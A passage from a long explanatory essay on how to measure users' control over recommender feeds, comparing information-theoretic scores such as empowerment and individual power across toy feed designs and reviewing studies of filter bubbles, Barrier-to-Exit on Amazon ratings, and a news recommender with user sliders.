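For topic C in the sponsored feed, best action gives 0.8, and so does averaging if we score C as a goal. Gain gives a lift of 4. Guarantee gives 0.8 if the platform may override at most one round in five, and 0 if it may override without limit. The two numbers for the feed as a whole are 1.38 bits for the user and 0.54 bits for the platform.

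Averaging over the platform's present policy treats the platform as a source of noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* likewise counts each agent's own actions as signal and all other agents' actions as interference, for any number of agents. But it then works out how the agents would act together by finding a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. An audit that only averages skips this step, so it may be wrong about a platform that changes its policy when users change their habits.

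### Dividing up the uncertainty

The two numbers come from a standard identity in information theory. Before we know anything about a round, our uncertainty about the topic is H(S). Learning which button the user pressed removes I(A; S) of it. Learning what the platform did then removes a further I(B; S | A), the information that the platform's action adds once we know the press. Whatever is left is chance:

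H(S) = I(A; S) + I(B; S | A) + H(S | A, B).

By the *chain rule*, the first two terms on the right add up to I(A, B; S), the information that the user's and the platform's actions together carry about the outcome. Since the chance term cannot be negative, the user's share and the platform's share add up to at most the entropy of the outcome.

In the sponsored feed with equal presses, H(S) is 1.92 bits and the user's share is 1.38 bits. The platform's decision to override matters only when the user presses B, C or D, which is three quarters of the time. A one-in-five decision has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the platform's share is 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54 bits. The two shares add up to 1.92 bits, which leaves no share for chance. If a fault caused the same overrides, the 0.54 bits would count as chance instead of the platform's share, and the user's share would stay the same.

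The limit applies to what the two sides do under a single pattern of behaviour. Their capacities can add up to more than the entropy, because each capacity is a maximum and the two sides might reach theirs under different conditions. Salge and colleagues found that when agents share an environment, one can sometimes increase its empowerment only by reducing another's, while in other settings all of them end up with high empowerment.

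Individual power can deduct for what the user does not decide, whereas empowerment only leaves it out. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a fully rational person whose possible goals are the outcomes themselves, individual power at ζ = 2 is at least the largest possible value of I(A; S) − H(S | A). The subtracted term covers everything that the press leaves open, whether the platform or chance decides it. In the random feed, the expression is 0 − 2 = −2 bits, exactly the individual power calculated earlier.

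### Influence that belongs to neither side

The split is less clear when the two sides' actions have an effect only in combination. In a sixth design, the *shuffled feed*, the platform draws a new shift of 0, 1, 2 or 3 each round, all equally likely. If the shift is 0, each button shows the option it is labeled with. If it is 1, button A shows B, button B shows C, and so on.

A user who does not know the shift has 0 bits of influence, because every button is equally likely to show every topic. A user who learns the shift before pressing has 2 bits, because they can work out which button will show the topic they want. Likewise, a platform that doesn't know which button the user will press has 0 bits, because its choice of shift makes no topic more likely than another. The button and the shift together still determine the topic completely.

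Information theorists call this *synergy*. The usual example, given in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012), is a device with two yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. Either input alone gives 0 bits of information about the output, while both together give 1 bit. The shuffled feed is a version of this example with four values instead of two.

The chain rule does not remove the problem, because it can start from either side. If we count the user first, the user's share is 0 bits and the platform's is 2. If we count the platform first, the platform's share is 0 and the user's is 2. The order matters in the sponsored feed as well:

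- With the user first, the user has 1.38 bits and the platform 0.54.
- With the platform first, the platform has 0.32 bits and the user 1.60.

The user's share is larger in the second calculation because there we assume we know whether an override occurred. When topic A appears, we can therefore tell whether the user asked for it. This is also why a clearly marked advertisement gave 1.60 bits earlier.

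*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses the second order. It measures a person's causal responsibility as H(Z | Y) / H(Z), the share of the uncertainty about the outcome Z that remains once we know Y, everything the automated part did. The sponsored feed's user scores 1.60/1.92 = 83%, against 72% if we count the user first. For the shuffled feed the formula gives 2/2 = 100%, even for a user who does not know the shift and gets a random topic whatever they press. Douer and Meyer designed the measure for people who have full knowledge of how the automation generally behaves, so it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to a feed whose rules users cannot see.

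Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, try to avoid the choice of order by separating the information that sources share from the information that appears only in combination. Subtracting one order's figure from the other's mixes these two parts, and the result can be negative. But *Quantifying unique information* (2013) reported that no fully satisfactory way to separate them had yet emerged. An auditor can do without one by reporting the user's influence before and after disclosure. Disclosure increases that influence only if the user can still affect what is shown. The figures are 0 and 2 bits for the shuffled feed, but both are 0 for a random feed in which the platform picks the topic, because knowing that the next item will be about A doesn't let the user change it.

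### Influence over the screen and influence over the person

So far the platform's score has measured its influence over what appears, but it could also measure its influence over what the user does next. *Transfer empowerment*, the potential causal influence of one agent on another, has been measured in both ways. Salge and Polani measured influence on what the other agent senses, while *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) measures influence on the other agent's later actions.

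In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues study the second kind in general terms. They define an agent's *plasticity* as the directed information from its observations to its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. For a feed, this means that the same quantity, in bits, measures both how much recommendations influence the user's behaviour and how much influence the platform has over the user.

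If a user of the random feed always presses the topic they have just seen, then over ten rounds their presses have no influence on the topics, but the topics determine every press after the first. This gives the platform 9 × 2 = 18 bits. If a user of the obeying feed picks buttons at random and ignores what appears, the user has 20 bits and the platform has 0. Abel and colleagues show that these two flows always sum to the total mutual information between presses and topics, which here cannot exceed 20 bits.

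A high figure for the platform is not necessarily bad, since recommendations are useful partly because they can change what a person does next. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse has no control. In the last room the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. The obeying feed resembles the last room because it never shows anything the user did not ask for.

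Under this definition, if the environment can respond to each action in only one way, the agent's plasticity is always 0, because nothing the environment did could have gone differently. The narrowed feed would therefore have no influence over its users, even though someone at the platform decided to drop topics C and D. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures influence on the agent's beliefs or memories instead of its actions, because even a fixed environment can seem random to an agent that forgets part of what it has seen. For a feed, an auditor could instead treat the choice of rule as one of the platform's actions. If the platform was equally likely to keep the obeying feed, its choice changes what users see when they press C or D, which is half of all presses, so the choice has 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits of influence over the screen.

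Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, also start from what a firm could do, but they measure the effect on people directly. For each action f that the firm could take, they compare a user's data now, z(u), with what it would be after the action, z_f(u). *Performative power* is the largest average difference that any available action would cause:

P = sup over f of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

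If z is the number of minutes a person spends on gardening videos each week, P is also in minutes. The effect of any single action is a lower bound on P, so an auditor does not have to test every action. For example, if moving gardening videos down one place cuts weekly viewing by an average of ten minutes, P is at least ten minutes. Hardt and colleagues propose using existing studies of display position in this way. In their theoretical model, performative power is greatest for a monopoly that can personalise its decisions. Competition and outside options reduce it, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services can have none.

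Minutes and bits can't be added into a single total, but they don't need to be. Performative power seems more useful as the second number when an auditor cares about what people watch, and the information split is better when the auditor cares about who decides what appears.

### The designs compared

The table below lists every design's scores, assuming equal presses wherever a score depends on the user's habits. The guarantee column assumes the platform must keep to the outcomes its design allows but may change how often each occurs. The last column counts the user first and assumes the random choices come from the platform rather than a fault.

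| Design | Exposure entropy (bits) | Mean reachability | Mean lift | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) | Mean guaranteed chance | User's share + platform's share (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 0 |
| Random | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 + 2 |
| Narrowed | 0.81 | 0.5 | 2.67 (A and B only) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 + 0 |
| Relabelled, shift known | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 0 |
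| Sponsored | 1.92 | 0.85 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 0.25 | 1.38 + 0.54 |
| Shuffled, shift unknown | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.25 | 0 + 2 |
| Shuffled, shift known | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 0 |

The random feed scores the same as the obeying feed on exposure entropy and higher than the sponsored and narrowed feeds, but it scores lower than those two on empowerment and individual power.

The order of the sponsored and narrowed feeds also depends on the measure. The sponsored feed scores higher on reachability, lift, empowerment and individual power, because it usually delivers any of the four topics. The narrowed feed scores higher on the guarantee, because its users can count on A and B, while users of the sponsored feed can count only on A if nothing limits the number of overrides. Both rankings are reasonable, because someone who wants topic C is better off with the sponsored feed's 80%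 chance today than with none, while someone who has to rely on getting topic B is better off with the narrowed feed.

The narrowed feed also scores better on the platform's share, at 0 bits against 0.54, but only because this measure counts just the choices that the platform still makes from round to round. A platform can therefore reduce its share to zero by making one restrictive choice and never changing it.

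If the user does not know the shift, the shuffled feed differs from the random feed only in what it guarantees. In the shuffled feed, every topic is always behind one of the buttons, so a user who presses at random is guaranteed a 25% chance of getting each topic.

### Random slots and paid slots

Random exploration is the easiest case to score. In the earlier epsilon-greedy example, an item the user can never bring to the top still appears once in a thousand rounds on average. Under Curmei and colleagues' definition, its lift is 0.001/0.001 = 1, which correctly shows that the user has gained nothing. Empowerment also gives no credit for the random draw. A measure based on goals with long deadlines would be misleading, because the item has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand rounds. The platform can also stop exploring at any time.

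Lift can stay the same even when paid placement reduces the user's control. Suppose the sponsored feed raises its overrides from 20% of rounds to 80%. The highest chance of seeing B falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the default chance falls from 0.2 to 0.05, so the lift is still 4. Empowerment and reachability both reflect the change, and the user's share drops from 1.38 bits to 0.31.

But the platform's share is 0.54 bits both times, because an event that happens four times in five is as uncertain as one that happens once in five. If the platform overrode every press, its share would be 0, even though it would decide everything. The second number should therefore be the platform's capacity, the most influence it could have by varying its overrides. With equal presses, this is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 bits at any level of advertising. A contract or law that limited overrides to one round in five would lower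 it to 0.54 bits.

### Removed and demoted items

When a platform removes an item, the item's reachability falls to zero, which correctly reflects the lost option. Its lift becomes 0/0, so an auditor may drop it from the average. Average lift can then rise if the removed items had the lowest lift. Reachability does not measure whether a removal was justified, since it falls to zero whether the item was a fraudulent advertisement or a local newspaper.

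Demotion is harder to score because the item is still available. Suppose a newspaper's posts used to fill 10% of a user's feed and now fill 0.1%, but searching for the newspaper by name still brings it up every time. Reachability is 1 before and after. Lift rises from 10 to 1,000, so a measure intended to reward user control gives the platform a higher score for demoting the newspaper. The difference between reachability and feed share also rises, but only from 0.9 to 0.999.

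"No change" is a fair description of the options of a reader who knows the newspaper's name, but it is wrong for someone who has never heard of the newspaper and could only have found it in the feed. A measure of goal attainment can capture that loss if it models what such a person knows. Performative power would also capture it, as a fall in the time people spend reading the newspaper.

### Defaults, autoplay and hidden settings

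Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. Suppose the platform picks the next topic at random, and the user can stop the video and choose any of the four topics instead. Best action scores 1 and empowerment scores 2 bits, both the maximum, whatever the user usually does. If the user lets nine videos out of ten play and otherwise chooses a topic at random, knowing the platform's pick leaves 0.50 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the next topic. The user's share by Douer and Meyer's formula is therefore 25%.

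Both results are correct, but each would mislead on its own. Full marks don't show how much the default determines in practice. The 25% could be read as a loss of control, when the user may be content to let someone else choose the music. Douer and Meyer make a similar observation about weapon systems that a human operator can always overrule. The operator's actual share of the outcome is often low, so they argue that keeping a human in the loop is not enough to ensure meaningful control. For autoplay, the best rule is to report two numbers, one for what users could do and one for how much their viewing changes when the platform turns the default on or off.

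Gain is a bad rule for scoring defaults because it gives a platform a lower score when its defaults match what users want. If autoplay always continues with topic C for a user who wants C, the default probability of C is already 1, so the lift is only 1. The same user would get a much higher lift on a platform whose defaults rarely matched what they wanted.

A setting that few people find raises a different problem. Suppose a switch deep in a menu turns the random feed into the obeying feed, and 5% of users know about it. Scoring by the best action gives everyone a 1, because the switch is in the action set. Averaging over what users know gives a 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 29% chance of getting a requested topic, barely more than the 25% in the random feed. The average is much more useful to a regulator. The best-action score shows what the platform could achieve by moving the switch to the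 home screen. A legal guarantee that the switch will stay does little for the 95% who don't know it exists, which is presumably why the Amsterdam court considered where Meta had put its switch as well as whether there was one.

Other settings are easy to find but may not last. Csaky divides every interface into a part that the agent controls and a part that the environment controls, such as permissions and limits on use. A "show me less of this" button is in the user's part, but its effect depends on a permission that the platform can withdraw. Averaging, best action and gain all score the button as if that permission were permanent. A score that counts only guaranteed options gives the button no value until the platform is obliged to keep it working, which understates its worth to people who use it every day. An auditor should therefore report both the present score and the guaranteed score.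 For example, Instagram's non-profiled feed may have the same present score in the Netherlands as elsewhere, but only Dutch users have a court order protecting it.

### Additions to the catalogue

If the obeying feed adds a fifth topic, E, but no button leads to it, users can do exactly what they could before. Empowerment stays at 2 bits, and individual power also stays the same because unattainable goals add nothing to it. Mean reachability, however, falls from 1 to 4/5. A platform that reported this average would have a reason not to expand its catalogue, so an auditor comparing two dates should use the same list of items for both and report additions separately.

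If the platform also adds a button for E, empowerment and individual power rise to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, which is reasonable if E is really a new topic. The rise in lift is less reasonable. With five buttons pressed equally often, each topic's default probability drops from 1/4 to 1/5, so the lift of topic A rises from 4 to 5, even though the user's ability to get A hasn't changed.

### Compared with what?

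Empowerment, reachability and individual power describe a feed at one moment. To tell whether the platform has widened or narrowed someone's options, an auditor has to compare two scores on the same measure. Lift cannot show the policy's own effect, because it compares a user's best action with their usual behaviour under the same policy.

A user of the sponsored feed has 1.38 bits of empowerment. Without the platform, they would know only of websites about topics A and B. A chronological feed would let them follow an account on A, B or C, but not D, because nobody posts about it. Last year the platform ran the obeying feed. The law entitles them only to a non-profiled feed, which could show everyone topic A.

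| Baseline | Empowerment under the baseline | Sponsored feed compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| No platform | 1 bit | +0.38 bits |
| Chronological feed | 1.58 bits | −0.20 bits |
| Last year's policy | 2 bits | −0.62 bits |
| Legal entitlement | 0 bits | +1.38 bits |

This user has more choice than they would without the platform and more than the law requires, but less than they had last year and less than a simple list of recent posts would give them. The platform could therefore truthfully say it gives the user more choice, and a critic could truthfully say it gives them less, because they are using different baselines.

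"No platform" is the hardest baseline to estimate, because nobody knows which websites, shops or newspapers would exist without the platform. It also tends to make a dominant platform look better, since the platform's success may be why the alternatives are so poor. A chronological feed is easier to test, because an auditor can run one alongside the ordinary feed. But it depends on which accounts the user follows, and the recommender may have suggested most of them. A legal entitlement works for checking compliance, but it is a poor measure of whether users are better off, and the result can change when the law does. If the law required the obeying feed, the last figure in the table would be −0.62 instead of +1.38, even though the sponsored feed had not changed.

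Last year's policy is the best baseline for measuring option narrowing, because it lets an auditor compare what the same person could do before and after a change. But this baseline moves every year. If a feed loses 0.05 bits a year, each yearly comparison will show a loss of only 0.05 bits, even though users will have lost half a bit after ten years. An auditor can avoid this problem by always measuring against the same year.

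## What studies of real systems and real users show

Outside researchers rarely have the records needed to compare a feed with last year's version. They usually have a log of what people saw, clicked or rated. Such a log can show that a feed has become less varied, but not what the platform would have recommended if those people had behaved differently. Only a few studies change users' actions or settings and observe the result, and they provide the most direct evidence on option narrowing.

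### Do feeds become narrower?

Eli Pariser coined the term *filter bubble* for personalisation that isolates people from other viewpoints and content. Tien Nguyen and colleagues studied filter bubbles with data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. As far as they knew, their paper *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) was the first to measure a filter bubble by the variety of content that individual users receive.

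Nguyen (2014) explains the method in a blog post. The team described films by tags that users had written, and divided each person's history into blocks of ten ratings. They dropped the first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had suggested those films to learn about the new user. They also dropped ratings from the next three months, when people may still have been rating films they saw before joining. They then compared the variety of films at the start and end of each history. The "following" group took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and the "ignoring" group never took any.

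The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly less varied over time, and so did the films that people rated. But choices narrowed less among people who followed the recommendations than among people who ignored them, and those who followed them gave films higher ratings. Nguyen's dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), also reports that people who followed recommendations received more varied ones.

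Nguyen suggests that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences and that recommenders can help people keep some variety. The second claim needs stronger evidence, because people decided for themselves whether to follow the recommendations. Someone watching every film by one director has little use for recommendations, and their viewing would narrow anyway. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, also object that Nguyen's comparison leaves out everyone who followed recommendations only some of the time.

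Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) used a simulation in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* to explain how viewing could narrow without a recommender. In the simulation, people who enjoy a western expect to like other westerns more, and they are also more certain of it. Suppose someone is sure they would rate a western 3 out of 5, but thinks they are equally likely to rate a musical 1 or 5. Both average 3, so a cautious person chooses the western. If a recommender correctly predicts a 5 for the musical, it removes the uncertainty, and the person tries the musical.

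In the same model, recommendations make users more alike. In the earlier example, four people each see a different topic, so entropy is 0 bits for each person and 2 bits for the pool. If a recommender persuades all four to divide their time equally between topics A and B, each person's entropy rises to 1 bit but the pool's falls to 1 bit. A platform could report this as a gain in variety by citing individual entropy, while a critic could cite the pool's entropy to report a loss. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* also finds that more varied viewing does not always leave users better off.

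The MovieLens study measures exposure diversity and the variety of films people later rated, not reachability or any other count of options. It still illustrates the need for a baseline, because a decline in variety is weak evidence against a platform if the same people's choices would have narrowed anyway.

A stronger design is to change the feed and compare the same people before and after. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a system to do this on X over three weeks. It recorded every post that loaded in participants' browsers in the first week and intervened in their home timelines in the second. The researchers also tracked how participants' perceptions changed. Stable differences between people cannot explain a change within one person's timeline. A big news story in the second week could explain it, and ruling that out requires a comparison group that keeps the ordinary timeline.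 Because the design varies the platform's policy and not users' actions, it can show how a policy affects exposure but not how much users could have changed their exposure themselves.

### Does it become harder to change course?

A person may be content with a narrow feed until their interests change. Rakova and Chowdhury therefore propose *Barrier-to-Exit*, a measure of how much effort a user must make before the system recognises that they have lost interest in a category. The calculation has three steps:

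1. For each category and period, multiply each of the user's ratings by how well the item fits the category, then add the results. This total is the user's *revealed preference* for the category.
2. Find the mean and standard deviation of the revealed preference over recent periods. The upper threshold is the mean plus two standard deviations, and the lower threshold is the mean minus two. Average each threshold over all categories.
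3. Find a stretch of time that begins with a revealed preference above the upper threshold and ends with one below the lower threshold. The barrier is the sum of the revealed preferences in between.

For example, suppose the average mean is 7 and the average standard deviation is 2.5, so the thresholds are 12 and 2. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the thresholds stay the same while a reader gradually gives up thrillers, and that every book fits the category perfectly.

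| Month | Ratings given to thrillers | Revealed preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The reader starts above 12 and ends below 2, and the months in between total 9 + 7 + 4 = 20. Rakova and Chowdhury's own formula also includes the first and last months, which gives 34.

This calculation does not use the recommendations, so the same ratings give the same barrier whatever the platform's policy. Rakova and Chowdhury tried the measure on public MovieLens data, which contain people's ratings but not the lists that the site showed them. If a user's ratings for topic A fall in the same way in the obeying feed and the random feed, both get the same score, although only the user of the obeying feed could have stopped seeing A at once. A high score may mean that the platform kept recommending thrillers or that the user lost interest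 slowly.

Adding up ratings also treats dislike as a weak form of liking. A reader who gives ten thrillers one star each has a revealed preference of 10, twice that of a reader who gives a single thriller five stars. Someone who gives thrillers low ratings to get rid of them therefore raises their own barrier.

A more serious problem is that only people who complete the change get a score. A reader who tries for years to get away from thrillers but never drops below the lower threshold gets no barrier score. If a platform made it impossible to leave a category, its most trapped users would be missing from the average.

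Rakova and Chowdhury call the measure a proxy and say a full analysis would require knowing what would have happened in other circumstances. They illustrate the measure with one MovieLens user and 16 tags, such as "dystopia" and "time travel", and say it does not easily generalise across users. They suggest that a platform could show users their own barriers and let them adjust the thresholds.

### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

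*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied the measure to about 51 million Amazon book ratings, given by roughly 15 million users between 1998 and 2018. About 350,000 of them had given more than 20 ratings, and only about 51,000 had changed their preferences in the way the measure requires. Those 51,000 users provided 84,806 barriers in 330 categories.

Amazon's data did not include scores for how well a book fits a category, so Rystrøm estimated those scores from how often categories occur together. He then fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between users and between categories, and for how many ratings each person gave while their preferences were changing. Barrier-to-Exit rose by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over twenty years (1.018²⁰ ≈ 1.43).

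With so many observations, the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. But the number of ratings has a larger effect on the barrier than the passage of time. In Rystrøm's model, doubling the number of ratings raises the barrier by 53% (2^0.613 ≈ 1.53). Rystrøm found little relation between the number of ratings and time, and the model adjusts for the number of ratings. Still, the measure depends heavily on how actively people rate books.

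Rystrøm concedes that the sample consists mainly of very active users, so the results may not apply to Amazon's customers in general. It excludes people who buy books without rating them. Ratings are also a poor guide to the recommender's behaviour, because Amazon probably learns more from browsing and purchases, and people write reviews partly to help other customers. The early years have few observations, which makes the long-term trend less certain. Removing some problematic categories gave similar results, as did using a different type of model, although that model fitted the data poorly.

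The paper describes the trend as evidence that Amazon's recommender made it harder to change preferences, but also says it did not find a "smoking gun". The more cautious statement is right, because the barrier could also have risen if different kinds of people started reviewing books, or if readers lost interest in categories more gradually. The data cannot separate these explanations without a similar bookshop for comparison, one that had no recommender or kept the same one for twenty years.

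### From ratings to a test of switching

In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated recommendations to MovieLens users and found that variety fell substantially. Once a user's recommendations had narrowed, the user had difficulty broadening them by changing only their own ratings. Although the users were simulated, this finding is relevant to recourse, and it seems less encouraging than the earlier audits of trained models, in which users could make many unlikely films much more likely. The results need not conflict, because those audits looked for the best possible ratings in a single round, and the ratings a person would think of may achieve much less.

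Rystrøm suggests testing platforms with test accounts, also called "sock puppets". To measure how hard it is for users to change their recommendations, an auditor could have one set of accounts watch 200 thrillers and give another set no history. Every account would then search for gardening videos and choose them whenever they appeared. The auditor would count the actions each account needed before half of its recommendations were about gardening. If new accounts needed 10 and thriller accounts needed 40, the viewing history would have added 30 actions.

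This test would avoid the main problems with Barrier-to-Exit, because the auditor observes the recommendations and can include accounts that never succeed. If a fifth of the thriller accounts still got few gardening videos after 500 actions, the auditor would report those accounts separately instead of dropping them. Repeating the same script every year would show whether switching had become harder. The result would apply only to that script, since a better strategy might work faster and an ordinary user might do worse.

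### A news feed with sliders

Experiments with user controls change what users can do, so they can provide better evidence about options. For *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024), Liu, Shivaram and colleagues built a recommender for American political news and tested it on 102 people. All of them could vote articles up or down. Half could also see which topics and political positions the system had inferred for them, and could correct these with sliders.

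The researchers collected 40,000 articles from 41 news sources, with equal numbers at each of five positions from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). They used 5,000 to train the system and recommended articles from the rest. Participants first gave their views on 11 topics, such as taxes and abortion, and the system based its first recommendations on their answers. An article's score was 0.4 times a prediction of whether the participant would vote for it, plus 0.3 times its match with their preferred topics and 0.3 times its match with their preferred positions. The sliders changed the last two parts. Each participant voted on 30 articles, which took about an hour. The slider page opened automatically after every five articles.

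Liu and colleagues measured the 200 highest-ranked articles for each participant at the start and end of the study. *Extremeness* is the articles' average distance from the political centre, on a scale from 0 to 2. The table divides participants into thirds by the extremeness of their first recommendations.

| Initial extremeness | Change with votes only | Change with votes and sliders | p-value of the difference |
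|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.12 | +0.15 | 0.034 |
| Medium | −0.12 | −0.43 | 0.023 |
| High | −0.01 | −0.40 | 0.024 |
| Everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 | 0.103 |

People who started with moderate news used the sliders to get somewhat more extreme news, and people who started with more extreme news used them to get less extreme news. These changes partly cancel out in the overall average. This is what one would expect if the sliders gave people more control and different people wanted different things.

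The evidence is weak, though. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the sliders had no effect. Running several tests makes it more likely that one will give a low p-value by chance, so Liu and colleagues also use a stricter limit of 0.0125. None of their comparisons between the two groups meets it, for extremeness or any other measure. Each third contained only 34 people, divided between the two groups.

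Political diversity, which the study measured by normalised entropy, fell by 0.16 for people who could only vote and by 0.17 for people with sliders. The sliders did not help if judged by exposure diversity alone, but diversity can fall because people get what they ask for. Suppose half of a person's articles are at −2 and half at +2. The articles' extremeness is 2 and their normalised entropy is 1/log₂ 5 = 0.43. If the person asks for centrist news and gets only articles at 0, both figures drop to 0.

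The sliders added to the action set but did not let users choose how varied their news should be. Each political slider set the average position of the articles on a topic, so a person who wanted to read both liberal and conservative views on taxes could not ask for them. A setting of 0 could produce a mixture of the two or only centrist articles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a more detailed interface, but warn that it might overwhelm people.

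Some people may have used the sliders to correct the system's mistakes rather than to escape a filter bubble. More participants were Republicans (47) than Democrats (35), yet the initial recommendations leaned liberal for most people. The average position was −1.9 in the most liberal third, −1.0 in the middle third and 0.9 in the most conservative third. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Republicans in their sample may have held relatively liberal views, or that the questions, which came from a 2017 survey, were out of date. If outdated questions caused the lean, people who moved towards the centre were correcting a wrong guess about their views. That control is still useful, and people who could only vote either had less of it or used it less.

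The study shows what people did with the controls in one hour, not the most they could have done. It does not calculate reachability or goal attainment, because nobody knows what each participant was trying to get. Since the code is public, another researcher could probably calculate how far the sliders and votes can each move the recommendations and compare those limits with what participants achieved.

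### Feeling in control and being in control

Participants with sliders enjoyed the system somewhat less but felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work. Those without sliders at first agreed that they had seen a variety of political views, but agreed much less after Liu and colleagues showed them a chart of the articles' positions. People's impressions of their own feeds can therefore be wrong even after an hour of close attention, so surveys are a limited way to measure exposure and an even more limited way to measure options.

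Much of the research on controls relies on users' impressions. *Out of control?*, a book chapter about an experiment with 248 people, reports that explicit settings for a news recommender increased people's perceived agency. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok that let them set how much their searches, location, friends' activity and other data affected their recommendations. It also included a "data diary" that explained how their actions had changed their recommendations. In interviews, participants said the features helped them understand and influence the system. But the mock-up had no recommender behind it, so it could not show whether the controls would work.

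People can feel in control of a feed even when their input doesn't change it, so a better experiment would give one group a working slider, a second group a slider with no effect, and a third group no slider. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the slider's changes to the feed, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of merely having something to adjust. Fabbri has studied feed controls on a purpose-built short-video platform, where researchers can vary the interface this way without a company's permission.

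To measure options as well as satisfaction, the researchers would also assign each volunteer a goal, as in the goal-attainment test described earlier. This would require many more people than most of these studies had. Suppose 25% of people without a control find what they are looking for, and the control raises this to 35%. An experiment would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With 51 in each group, as in the news experiment, it would have the same chance only if the control raised success to about 50%.

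The same test would work for a control that lets people describe what they want in their own words. This makes the action set practically unlimited, but it widens people's options only if the feed responds. The auditor should check the recommendations immediately after the request and again after a week of ordinary use. If the feed shows gardening videos for ten minutes and then returns to thrillers, the request has worked like a brief search and given the user no lasting control.

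### What data an outside auditor would need

The measures differ considerably in what they require. Only exposure diversity can come from an ordinary log alone.

| Measure | What the auditor needs to record | What the auditor needs to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure diversity | Every item people saw, with its topic and date | Nothing |
| Reachability | Each item's probability of appearing after each action | Ratings, searches and settings |
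| Empowerment | The outcomes of each strategy, over many repetitions | Strategies, assigned at random |
| Goal attainment | Whether people found what they were looking for | Goals, assigned at random |
| Change in wants | People's stated interests over many months | The platform policy |
| Guaranteed options | The laws and commitments that bind the platform | The platform's permitted choices, on paper |

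Even measuring exposure requires more than a list of clicks or ratings. Nguyen's team could tell which films people chose from MovieLens's recommendations, while Rystrøm could see only which books people had rated. An auditor also needs to know which version of the feed each person had. Combining data from users of Meta's old and new Dutch interfaces, for example, would give results that describe neither version.

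For measuring reachability, the most valuable record is the system's probability of selecting each item. If an item appears once in a thousand rounds on average, an auditor who can only watch the feed needs about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the platform supplies the probability, a single record is enough. The auditor also needs the full list of available items, because a log of what people saw omits items that never appeared.

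Most of these tests do not require records of real people's behaviour, which are sensitive. A platform could give auditors a copy of its current recommender, where they could create artificial accounts, choose each account's actions and receive the resulting probabilities. This would let them test actions that few real users have tried. Measuring long-term changes in what people want would still require volunteers, who could agree to share their data and answer questions over many months.

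Auditors would also have to check that the copy behaves like the real feed. Rystrøm points out that companies have the best data for auditing themselves but may not report unfavourable results accurately. Recordings from volunteers' browsers, like those Wang and colleagues collected on X, would provide an independent check. If the copy gives an item a 20% chance of appearing after a certain search, the item should appear in about 200 of 1,000 such searches on the live platform. A count as low as 120 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and the auditor could ask the company to explain the difference.
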